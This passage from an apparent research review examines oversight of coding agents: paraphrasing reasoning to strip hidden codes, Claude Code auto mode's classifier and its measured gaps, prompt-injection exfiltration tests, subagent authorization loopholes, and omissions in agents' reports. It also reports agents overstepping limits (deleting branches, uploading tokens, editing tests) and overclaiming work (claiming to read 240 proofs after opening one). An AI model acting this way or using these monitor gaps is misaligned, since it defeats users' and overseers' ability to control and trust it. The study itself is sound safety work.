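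Paraphrasing the model's reasoning while it was still thinking was harder to assess. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%, even without paraphrasing. A drop in accuracy after live paraphrasing could therefore mean that the paraphraser had removed a code or that the unfamiliar format had distracted the model. Further training on the new format might remove the distraction, but it would also give the model a chance to adapt its code.

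Paraphrasers also change the meaning by accident. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to compare 100 pieces of reasoning in each of three fields with their paraphrases. GPT-5.1 rated the two versions equivalent 98% of the time in science, 93% in mathematics and 92% in logic, where intricate arguments sometimes lost a nuance. If those rates held for an agent that reasons before each of 50 tool calls, about one to four passages per run would be altered.

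In one example from the Claude experiment, the model correctly worked out that a trigonometric expression equals −2, then wrote, "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphraser changed this to "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation," which turned caution about a correct result into a false statement. A monitor looking for agents that knowingly report wrong results could flag the paraphrased version.

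The timing of paraphrasing also involves a trade-off. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that paraphrasing during training could keep the reasoning readable. If the model drifts into a private language, the paraphraser garbles it, the model does worse, and training steers it back. But training also gives the model practice at getting information past that particular paraphraser. In earlier research cited in the roadmap, two models trained to communicate secretly did so despite a paraphraser. The roadmap therefore suggests adding the paraphraser only after training, or switching to a very different one. If the model performs as well as before, it probably doesn't depend on a code that the paraphraser removes.

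That test is still in use. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a "paraphrasability" measure, which compares the probabilities a model assigns before and after someone rewords its reasoning. The measure doesn't detect codes that survive rewording, such as the choice of one example over another.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose looking at who benefits from the text instead. They compare a receiver that may know the code with a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that does not. The steganographic gap is

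Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

where I is how much the text improves each model's performance on a task. Suppose both models answer 40% of questions correctly without the text. With it, the receiver answers 80% and the sentinel 60%. The text is worth 40 points to one and 20 to the other, so the gap is 20 points, and half of the text's value is available only to the receiver. This can expose a code that no paraphraser would remove, but it requires a sentinel that is really comparable. If the sentinel is simply worse at the task, it may get less from perfectly ordinary reasoning.

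Agents' output is also harder to paraphrase because much of it is code and commands. A paraphraser can reword a remark freely, but it can't reorder two function calls unless it understands the program well enough to know the order doesn't matter. Roger and Greenblatt note that a trusted paraphraser has to be weaker than the model it checks, so it will often lack that understanding. It also can't supply a motive the agent never wrote down. As with ledgers, the original text is worth keeping so that a reviewer can tell whether a suspicious sentence came from the agent or the paraphraser.

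## Claude Code's auto mode, which judges actions without the agent's explanations

Bercovich and colleagues deleted agents' commentary to find out how much worse a monitor would perform without it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" for everyday use in which a second AI model, the classifier, judges the agent's riskier actions without reading its explanations.

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention. They could avoid the requests by confining the agent to a sandbox, which takes effort to configure, or by switching off all the checks. Auto mode is a compromise in which a classifier judges actions before they run, so it can prevent harm, unlike a monitor that reviews finished runs.

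Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for two kinds of error. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared server for a test server. In both cases, the agent has no hostile plan for a monitor to find in its reasoning. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

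### Actions that skip the classifier

Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

- The agent may read and search files freely, and may do anything that the user's own rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
- The agent may also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later through version control, the software that records changes to the code.
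- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and the launch of further agents.

The agent that repaired the date parser took its decisive step when it edited the test file. Auto mode would not have checked that edit, because the file belongs to the project. The agent's shell commands only ran the tests. A user who looked through the version history could still find the edit.

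*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's goal was clear but how much the agent was allowed to change was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of these were edits to project files, which were never sent to the classifier. In cleanup tasks, agents often found that the expected command-line tool was missing and instead edited the files that record the system's state. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions in those tasks.

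### Why Anthropic strips the rest

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes all tool results and the agent's prose, including the short descriptions attached to tool calls. If a user asks the agent to delete old branches, the classifier reads the request, the command that lists the branches and the command that deletes some of them. It doesn't read the list that the first command returns, or a remark by the agent that the branches look abandoned.

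One reason for removing the agent's prose is to stop the agent from persuading the classifier. An agent might write that an action "is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and a classifier that read this might allow the action.

Anthropic removes the tool results to protect the classifier from prompt injection, because a hostile instruction that misleads the agent could mislead the classifier too. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation", and the agent follows it. The classifier sees an attempt to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, and can block it without access to the file.

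A separate filter scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain such instructions. An attack therefore has to get past the filter, mislead the agent and produce an action that looks safe and wanted.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode's checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The test could therefore show almost nothing about how much the classifier helps, let alone how much it helps to hide the agent's explanations from it.

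Stripping also gives no protection when the hostile instruction comes from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a harmful step buried in it. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that a classifier has nothing unusual to catch because the user asked for the action. It has since added sending private data outside the project to the actions the classifier should block even if the user requests them.

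### Comparing three views

Anthropic also tried other views on a set of real overeager actions.

| What the classifier reads | Result |
|---|---|
| User messages, tool calls, the agent's prose and tool results | Worse at detecting overeager actions than the chosen view |
| User messages and tool calls | The view Anthropic chose |
| Tool calls only | Fewest misses, but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for |

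Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison. It suggests that a shorter text is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision. The comparison can't separate these two explanations because the fullest view added the agent's prose and the tool results together. A short extract from the tool results might help if length was the main problem, but if the problem was the agent's arguments, Anthropic could restore the results and leave out only the prose.

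Removing commentary had the opposite effect in Terminal Wrench, probably because those agents openly discussed cheating, whereas an overeager agent's commentary tends to justify its actions.

The result for tool calls alone also makes sense. Without the user's messages, the classifier can't mistake a vague remark for permission, but it can't recognize real permission either, because a command to delete a branch looks the same whether or not the user asked for it.

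### Two stages and three sets of errors

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. An action that passes goes ahead. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier reads the same text again, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, which saves the time and expense of written reasoning.

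Anthropic measured auto mode's errors on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would stop 850, and the second would release all but 40 of them. The second stage also releases some dangerous actions, which is why misses rise in the other two columns. Both stages receive the same text, so the rise comes from the second stage judging it differently, not from lost information.

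Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It corresponds to about nine misses among 52 actions, a sample small enough that the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so it may be an average over repeated tests. Each of the 52 actions was included because an employee refused it or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and compare the views, which could make the rates look better than they would on new cases.

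A blocked agent receives the reason and may try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode escalates to the user. A false alarm therefore does little harm, since it usually means only one extra attempt, but a persistent agent also gets several tries at a harmful action. If each of three attempts at the same harmful result had an independent 17% chance of passing, there would be a 43% chance that at least one passed. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that recognizes one attempt is likely to recognize the next, and Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block.

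The classifier in these tests was Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the default is now Sonnet 5, so today's rates may differ.

### Mistaking a vague request for permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it detected that the agent was about to force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on a shared server. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), which doesn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier.

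Anwar and colleagues would call this elicitation error, because the monitor had the text it needed but misjudged it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The classifier misses far more dangerous actions when requests are ambiguous. In the test by Ji and colleagues, it judged 160 of the 253 actions. Of those, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Auto mode as a whole missed 81.0% of dangerous actions, counting the edits that the classifier didn't check. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figure of 17%, because they chose requests that left the limits unclear and ordinary users are often more specific.

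The rules on consent are now quite strict. Anthropic explains that writing "you can force-push" doesn't clear a block, because the user's message has to name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch. An approval normally covers one action. The August post gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions, so the effect of these rules is unknown.

The classifier also blocks actions it would otherwise allow if the user has prohibited them, for example by writing "don't push". But it looks for the prohibition in the conversation each time, so the prohibition may be lost when the conversation grows too long and Claude Code shortens it. Salle and colleagues found that prohibitions are especially likely to disappear in this way. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule, outside the conversation, for anything the agent must never do.

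### Auto mode against 1,053 testers

Checks with a 17% miss rate are better than no checks, but Anthropic conceded in March that they might be worse than a person who reviews every action carefully. In August, the company published a study of how carefully people review actions in practice.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

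Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so a person who clicks through requests adds very little as a backup.

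However, this was a company testing its own product, with paid testers who worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. People who could lose a week's work might read more carefully, though the approval rate among real users, which had reached 97%, suggests that many don't. Real users do pay attention to some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions.

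The dangerous commands were also easy to recognize from their text. The study doesn't cover harm that depends on a file's contents or on an ambiguous request, so the 89% is weak evidence about those cases.

Anthropic's data on real sessions also show less harm in auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

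### Where job abc123 came from

Removing the tool results has a cost that Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose a user writes, "Cancel my job." The agent lists the jobs on a shared cluster and then cancels job abc123. At least three things could have happened:

- The list showed one job under the user's name, and it was abc123.
- The list showed several jobs with similar names. The agent guessed, and abc123 belongs to a colleague.
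- The list didn't contain abc123, and the agent invented the number.

In all three cases the classifier receives the same request, the same command to list jobs and the same command to cancel one. Nothing in this input shows where the number came from, so a classifier with better judgment couldn't determine it either.

The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized, so it should block all three. A user with only one job gets an unnecessary interruption that naming the job would have prevented. Anthropic accepts such interruptions to keep hostile text away from the classifier.

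According to Anthropic, the classifier's current input also omits the agent's file reads and searches. If the agent found the job number in a file, the classifier gets no record of the lookup or of where the number came from.

Anthropic sometimes makes the agent put missing information in the command itself. If a command would delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the classifier can't determine the variable's value, it blocks the command. The agent can then resubmit it with the full path written out. This is safer than accepting an explanation, because the written path determines which folder is deleted, even if the agent is wrong about what the variable contains.

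### Facts added back to the view

Some commands can be harmless or destructive depending on a fact that only a tool result contains. The command "git reset --hard" discards changes that the user hasn't committed to the version history, so it may do no damage if there are none. Claude Code now checks for uncommitted work itself before such a command and reports to the classifier whether there is any. The check includes new files even if the project's settings would otherwise hide them. The agent has no part in reporting the result, and such a short report leaves little room for hostile text.

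A similar problem arises when an agent uploads code to a repository, which stores a project's files and history. Uploading code to the team's private repository may be routine, but uploading the same code to a public one could leak it. Anthropic announced in August that auto mode also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

The later configuration guide describes a more limited check, at least for reviews that Claude Code runs itself rather than on Anthropic's servers. In those reviews, Anthropic says, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its address and name suggest otherwise or the conversation contains evidence the classifier can read. If the agent asks the hosting service whether the repository is public, the answer is a tool result and doesn't reach the classifier, so the user has to mention it. The classifier also doesn't block an upload merely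 because the repository's status is unclear, so a missing fact can lead to a leak here, rather than to a block as with job abc123.

The added context seems to help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding runs and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, including repository visibility and the state of uncommitted work. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. New rules on handling data were added at the same time, so the extra context may not account for all of the improvement.

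Anything added to the classifier's view could also carry hostile text. The view now includes CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent that is often stored in the project, so anyone who can change that file can show text to the classifier. Anthropic doesn't let the classifier read rules from a project's settings files for the same reason.

### Harm inside the files a command runs

The classifier can read a script that the agent writes and then runs, because the agent wrote it in a tool call, but it can't read a script that was already in the project.

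*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this gap. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, a user asks the agent to run one of the project's own tools, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so nobody could tell the two apart by reading only the request and the command.

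Without any approval system, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under auto mode. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of an Anthropic model, so the product as sold might do better or worse. A stronger model would still have the same problem with any tool whose code it couldn't see.

The researchers' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what changes. An AI model then reads a short report of the effects and either keeps the changes or undoes them. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, with the same model making the decisions, harm fell to 6.9%. Caper blocked 2.0% of the safe twins, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

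The report of effects is also lossy. In a second set of tasks, its median length was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full trace of what the computer did. It works because it keeps changes to files, attempts to use the network and access to passwords, and drops thousands of routine operations.

Wu and colleagues also varied how much of the conversation the model could read. These tests used Caper outside Claude Code.

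| What the model reads | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, showing the model more of the conversation prevented more harm but also led it to block more of the safe twins. When the model had the report, adding the rest of the conversation made the results slightly worse, which matches Anthropic's experience that extra text can hurt. The command and its effects were enough here because no user wanted the tool to destroy a file. In ordinary work, the model would need the user's request to tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one.

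Caper can undo changes only inside the isolated copy, so it has to cut off the network while the command runs. A tool that behaves differently the next time it runs could also evade Caper.

### When one agent gives another its instructions

In Claude Code, an agent called the orchestrator can divide a task among subagents that it starts, each of which works in a separate conversation. The orchestrator's instruction appears in the subagent's conversation where the user's message would normally be. Because the classifier treats user messages as evidence of permission, whatever the orchestrator asks for looks authorized.

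Suppose a user asks why the nightly tests are failing. The orchestrator decides that the test database is corrupt and tells a subagent, "Delete the test database and rebuild it." A classifier that reads the subagent's conversation sees a specific request to delete the database, followed by a command that deletes it. The user asked only for an explanation, but that message is in a different conversation.

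An experiment in *Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses for agents, suggests that auto mode's decisions depend on where an instruction appears. The researchers got the agent to propose particular tool calls by putting an instruction in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions. Auto mode allowed some of the calls and denied others. When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call.

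Anthropic therefore added a check before each subagent starts, in which the classifier reads the subagent's task as written by the orchestrator. At that point the classifier still has the user's messages and can distinguish the orchestrator's idea from a user request, so it can refuse the task. The subagent's actions then go through the usual checks.

This helps most when the task description is explicit. An orchestrator might write only "get the test database working again", which sounds harmless. If the subagent then deletes the database, the classifier has to decide whether that instruction authorized the deletion, and it no longer has the user's words for comparison. The engineering post gives no error rates for this check.

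The classifier checks the subagent a second time when it finishes, because hostile text may have hijacked it during the task. This check covers the subagent's actions and, in the current version, its final report. The classifier can put a warning at the top of the report but can't withhold it. Anthropic notes that an orchestrator may trust a subagent's report more than the web pages it draws on, because the report seems to come from inside the system.

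## What coding agents leave out of their reports

An orchestrator that relies on a subagent's report is much like a developer who leaves a coding agent to work and later reads its final message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with logs of the agents' actions in 5,115 real coding sessions. On average, the final message referred to about one action in eleven. Much of that gap comes from how the study counts, and a reviewer doesn't need to know about most of the missing actions, but it is hard to tell which ones they do need to know about.

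### Where the sessions came from

The sessions in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) come from developers who installed a recording tool, Entire.io, and publish the recordings alongside their code. These developers are early adopters working in public, so they may not be typical. The release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions are from Claude Code.

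A session is a conversation that can include many requests. The study treats the agent's last message as the final report and compares it with every tool call in the session. But agents in this release sent about seven messages per session on average, so a developer who followed the conversation had read more than the last message. The earlier messages probably matter a good deal. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model answering questions about an agent's work scored 24% with only the latest report and 52% with all the reports up to that point.

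### Matching claims to actions

Claude Haiku 4.5 divided the reports into 20,641 separate claims and sorted them by kind:

- 62.7% described an action, such as editing a file.
- 32.0% described an outcome, such as "all tests pass".
- 5.3% described something the agent had not done, such as leaving a configuration file alone.

(The published counts for the three kinds add up to slightly less than the total.)

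A program matched each claim that named a file or a command to the first log entry containing that name. Rules like this settled 45% of the claims. Nearly all the rest went to a language model, which searched the session's actions for one that supported the claim.

The model was poor at judging whether claims were supported. In a check of 99 of its verdicts, a person who could not see them reached the same conclusion in only 55 cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model found support for 66 of the claims, and the person for 36. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions about how many claims were false. They keep their results on omission because a lenient matcher makes reports look more complete than they are, which would understate omissions.

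### What an omission score of 0.906 measures

The study defines omission as the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions in the log)

Mean omission, the share of a session's actions that no claim in the report matched, was 0.906, and the median was 0.949. Each claim can match only one action, so "I updated all twelve callers" counts as a reference to one edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. A report with those numbers can't score below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, however well the agent writes it. The one-action limit raises omission while the lenient matching lowers it, so it isn't clear that the researchers are right to call 0.906 an underestimate.

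Their other measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader can reconstruct. A model reads only the report and lists the actions it implies, using six types such as reading, writing and executing commands. The score is

F1 = 2 × (correctly listed actions) / (listed actions + logged actions)

The mean score was 0.202 and the median 0.143. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log, but length limits this score too. A reader who correctly lists four actions out of 59 scores 8/63, or 0.13. Both measures mostly show that reports are much shorter than logs, and they give a trivial file search the same weight as a deleted database.

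### A merge in eight actions

One claim the log did support was "Committed merge resolution." A merge combines two sets of changes to the same code, and where both change the same lines, somebody has to decide which version to keep. The log showed the merge, searches for leftover conflict markers, three edits, a commit and a push to the shared server. The example below adds invented details and treats that claim as the whole report.

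| Log | What the reviewer can't tell from the report |
|---|---|
| 1. Merge the main branch; three files conflict | Which files conflicted |
| 2. Search for conflict markers | Nothing that matters |
| 3. Edit billing.py | Which of two tax rates the agent kept, and why |
| 4. Edit config.py | Whether a colleague's new setting survived |
| 5. Edit dates.py | Whether the two versions of the function were compatible |
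| 6. Search again; no markers left | Whether the agent checked anything else, such as the tests |
| 7. Add every changed file and commit | Whether unrelated files got into the commit |
| 8. Push | Whether colleagues may already have the result |

The report is true, but it matches only one action in eight, so omission is 0.875. A reader would probably infer one edit and one command, which gives a recoverability of 4/10, or 0.4.

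Now suppose the agent adds one sentence, either "I searched for conflict markers" or "In billing.py I kept our tax rate instead of the one from main." Either sentence lowers omission to 0.75. No reviewer would act differently for knowing about the search, so leaving it out does no harm, but leaving out the tax rate could mean that customers get wrong bills. An omission is harmful if the missing fact would have led the reader to check something, ask a question or reject the work.

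The reviewer could still find the tax rate in the commit, but the report gives them no reason to look there. The commit doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests.

### Failures and risks that reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count actions but don't break omissions down by type. Xu and colleagues offer a better guide to what is lost, because they test what information a reader can recover from the reports. In their main experiment, an agent worked on 37 known problems in open-source Python projects. It investigated each problem, wrote a fix, ran the tests and assessed the remaining risks, reporting after each stage. A model extracted facts from the full record and turned them into 4,799 questions. A reader with the full record, including the agent's reasoning, scored 92.7%, the agent itself scored 93.6%, and a reader with only the accumulated reports scored 52.0%.

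The table shows the sources of the difference between the agent's answers and the report reader's. The last column is the part of each loss that an AI judge attributed to reports that didn't convey the fact. In the remaining cases, the reader usually missed or misread something that was in the report.

| Kind of information | Share of everything lost | Of that, not conveyed by the reports |
|---|---|---|
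| Facts about the code or task | 43% | 69% |
| Failures | 17% | 89% |
| Progress | 16% | 55% |
| State of the computer environment | 8% | 83% |
| Risks | 5% | 67% |
| Decisions | 4% | 68% |
| Rejected options | 4% | 73% |

Failures have the highest figure in the last column, but not every unreported failure matters. In one session, an agent working on the testing tool pytest temporarily undid its changes to compare test results with and without them. The command crashed before any test ran. The agent restored its changes, tried again and succeeded, and its reports gave only the final comparison. A reviewer probably wouldn't need to know about the failed attempt.

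A more serious omission occurred in a session on Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had worked out that on sites with certain custom user accounts, someone who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. Its reports did not convey this. A reviewer who knew might have asked for another fix or tested that case before release, although the example doesn't show that anyone made a wrong decision.

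Xu and colleagues made a similar distinction with an importance scale. At the top are facts whose absence could change the user's instructions or judgment, such as failures, assumptions and unexpected actions. Below them are facts that help explain progress, and then trivial details, which the study left out. Separately, two models judged which questions from a sample mattered for supervision. On the 125 that both considered relevant, the reader scored 55.3% with the reports and 91.4% with the full record. So agents don't seem to omit mainly trivia, though models judged the relevance and some questions were about details as minor as the names of test scripts.

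The report reader was still 35 points behind in the 30 of the 37 tasks where the final code passed hidden tests, even though the user had just asked the agent to assess the remaining risks.

The reports often mentioned the subject of a lost fact without giving enough detail. Two people examined 195 of the lost facts and estimated that this accounted for 55% to 59% of the loss, while subjects the reports didn't mention accounted for 34% to 42%. Adding another brief mention did not help the reader, but adding evidence from the record raised the reader's score by 19 points, or by 14 when the researchers excluded evidence that largely repeated the expected answer.

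### Why later changes to the code say little about harm

If omissions hide bad work, developers might have to correct more code after incomplete reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested this by checking whether developers later changed or removed lines the agent had written. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where they did (95% interval 0.6 to 2.5), after adjusting for session length and the numbers of actions and claims. This is a small dependence, although the paper's abstract states that omission did not depend on later correction.

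The result suggests that agents normally leave many actions out of their reports, even when a session goes well. A high omission score is therefore nearly useless as a warning that a particular session went badly.

It doesn't show that omissions are harmless. In a session with 59 actions, one action accounts for 1.7 percentage points. If every report on a corrected session had left out one more action, the one that mattered, the difference would have been about this size.

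Later changes to code are also a poor sign that the code failed. Developers rewrite working code because they dislike its style or have changed their minds, and Baumann and colleagues found in a later release of the data that people discarded about 30% of the code that agents wrote. More importantly, developers can correct only the problems they notice, just as OpenAI's employees could report only the incidents they noticed. Omissions therefore contribute less to the measured link when they hide faults better.

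### Reports that follow an abandoned plan

Agents often announce a plan before they start work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare plan and log in 2,646 sessions, and found that agents never carried out 28% of the planned steps on average. To measure how far the work departed from the plan, they reduced both to sequences of action types and calculated

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (length of plan)

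LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. If an agent plans to read, edit and run tests but only reads and edits, two of the three steps match, so divergence is 1/3. The mean divergence was 0.357.

They then asked whether the final report resembled the plan or the work:

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / (length of report)

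If the same agent's report implies an edit and a test run, both steps fit the plan but only the edit fits the log, so repair is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan. (This report would also be overclaiming, though a report can score above zero without stating anything false.)

Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was zero, so reports did not generally favor the plan. But repair rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents departed from it furthest. If that is right, a reviewer can't check an agent's work by comparing its report with its plan, because the two may agree most when the agent did something else.

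Some of this pattern may come from the method. The researchers assigned action types to plans and reports based on their wording, but to log entries based mainly on the tool used. Any systematic mismatch between the two methods would make the log look different from both texts, raising both divergence and repair. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed the result, but it wouldn't remove this problem. The researchers don't claim that agents mean to hide the change of plan.

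An agent that departs from its plan has not necessarily failed. Divergence did not predict whether developers later changed the code, although the data are compatible with the odds of a change being about a third higher or a quarter lower. In *From Plan to Action*, a study of 21,120 runs, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) found that a poor plan hurt agents' performance more than having no plan, so an agent may be right to abandon a poor one. But users do mind when an agent changes course without their agreement. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, 11.5% of cases involved an agent departing from the expected course, such as a plan it had shared with the user. If the agent reported what it changed and why, the user could object.

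### Telling a reviewer where to look

Agents can answer most questions about their work, so a reviewer who knows what to ask can usually find out what happened. The report therefore has to tell the reviewer enough to ask the right questions, which takes much less text than retelling the run.

A reviewer can learn what to test from an agent's untested assumption, even a wrong one. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that extended cattrs, a Python library for converting data. Developers can register their own conversion functions with the library, and partway through the run the agent wrote that its new code would still use them. An AI reviewer read this message and tested the claim with a function that always returned 999. The new code returned 1, which looked like a normal conversion but showed that the code was ignoring the registered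 function.

Luo and colleagues measured how much such remarks help across 339 pieces of agent-written code. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also written a third of the code, listed 882 problems by comparing the code with reference solutions. The same model then reviewed the code without seeing those solutions. Given the code changes and the project's files, it found 23.0% of the problems on average. Adding the complete run raised this to 25.9%, while adding a version of the run based on the agent's messages raised it to 29.0%. The best version, which linked points in the run to evidence, raised it to 30.4%. A few pages of the agent's own remarks therefore helped more than the complete run, though the reviewer still missed most of the listed problems.

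Asking for a better report also helps. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding summaries to the agents' existing reports. An ordinary summary barely changed the reader's score, from 51.2% to 51.8%. A summary with a fixed structure raised it to 59.7%, and one aimed at the kinds of information that reports usually lacked raised it to 68.6%. That last summary was more than three times as long as the ordinary one. When they instead rewrote whole reports at about the original length, with access to the full record, scores rose by about eight points whether or not the instructions named those kinds of information.

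For the merge, four sentences would be enough: "I merged main into the release branch and pushed the result. Three files conflicted. In billing.py both branches had changed the tax rate, and I kept the release branch's rate without confirming it. I did not run the tests." This report still omits five of the eight actions, but the reviewer knows that the tax rate needs checking, that the tests need to be run, and that colleagues may already have the code.

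Agents seldom write sentences like the last one, which say what they did not do. Such statements occurred about once in every five reports. Yet reviewers need them most, because a check that was never run leaves no output to find.

A program could add some of these facts to the report instead of the agent. Only 0.3% of the logged actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions. That is about one for every five sessions, so listing them all would barely lengthen the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest a similar aid for outcomes, in which the interface marks a claim such as "all tests pass" if the log contains no action that could have verified it.

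## Reports that claim more than the agent did

Some agents report work they never did. In one experiment, an agent assigned to vet 240 mathematical proofs opened only one and reported that it had read all 240 in full. That report was false, whereas a coding agent's final report that leaves out a failed test may contain no false statements.

### Comparing the report with the run

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define this fault by comparing two yes-or-no judgments: whether the run shows that the agent completed the task as the user required, and whether the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, an agent overclaims when

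φ_exec < φ_report

where φ_exec is the judgment about the run and φ_report the judgment about the report.

| | Report claims completion | Report does not claim completion |
|---|---|---|
| Run shows completion | Accurate report | Report that is too modest |
| Run does not show completion | Overclaiming | Honest report of failure |

Suppose an agent can't open the file a user named and works from a web page instead. It overclaims only if it hides the substitution. By this definition, the agent that skipped the leap-year test arguably overclaimed too, because a user would take its message to mean that the job was done. Omission and overclaiming are hard to separate when each statement in a message is defensible but the whole leaves a false impression.

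Neither judgment depends on what the agent intended. The agent may have invented a result, lost track of half the task or believed a subagent's false report, and all three count the same. This suits an overseer, who can compare a report with a run but can't observe a motive. It also means that the rate of overclaiming includes honest mistakes as well as lies.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single pieces of work. The paper defines overclaiming as reporting an action, or a degree of completeness, that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. An agent can therefore overclaim on a task it got right, for example if it finds every fault in a program but claims to have read files it skipped.

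### The unread-files experiment

Smyth and colleagues gave agents five review tasks that were long but feasible, and planted defects in the files.

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
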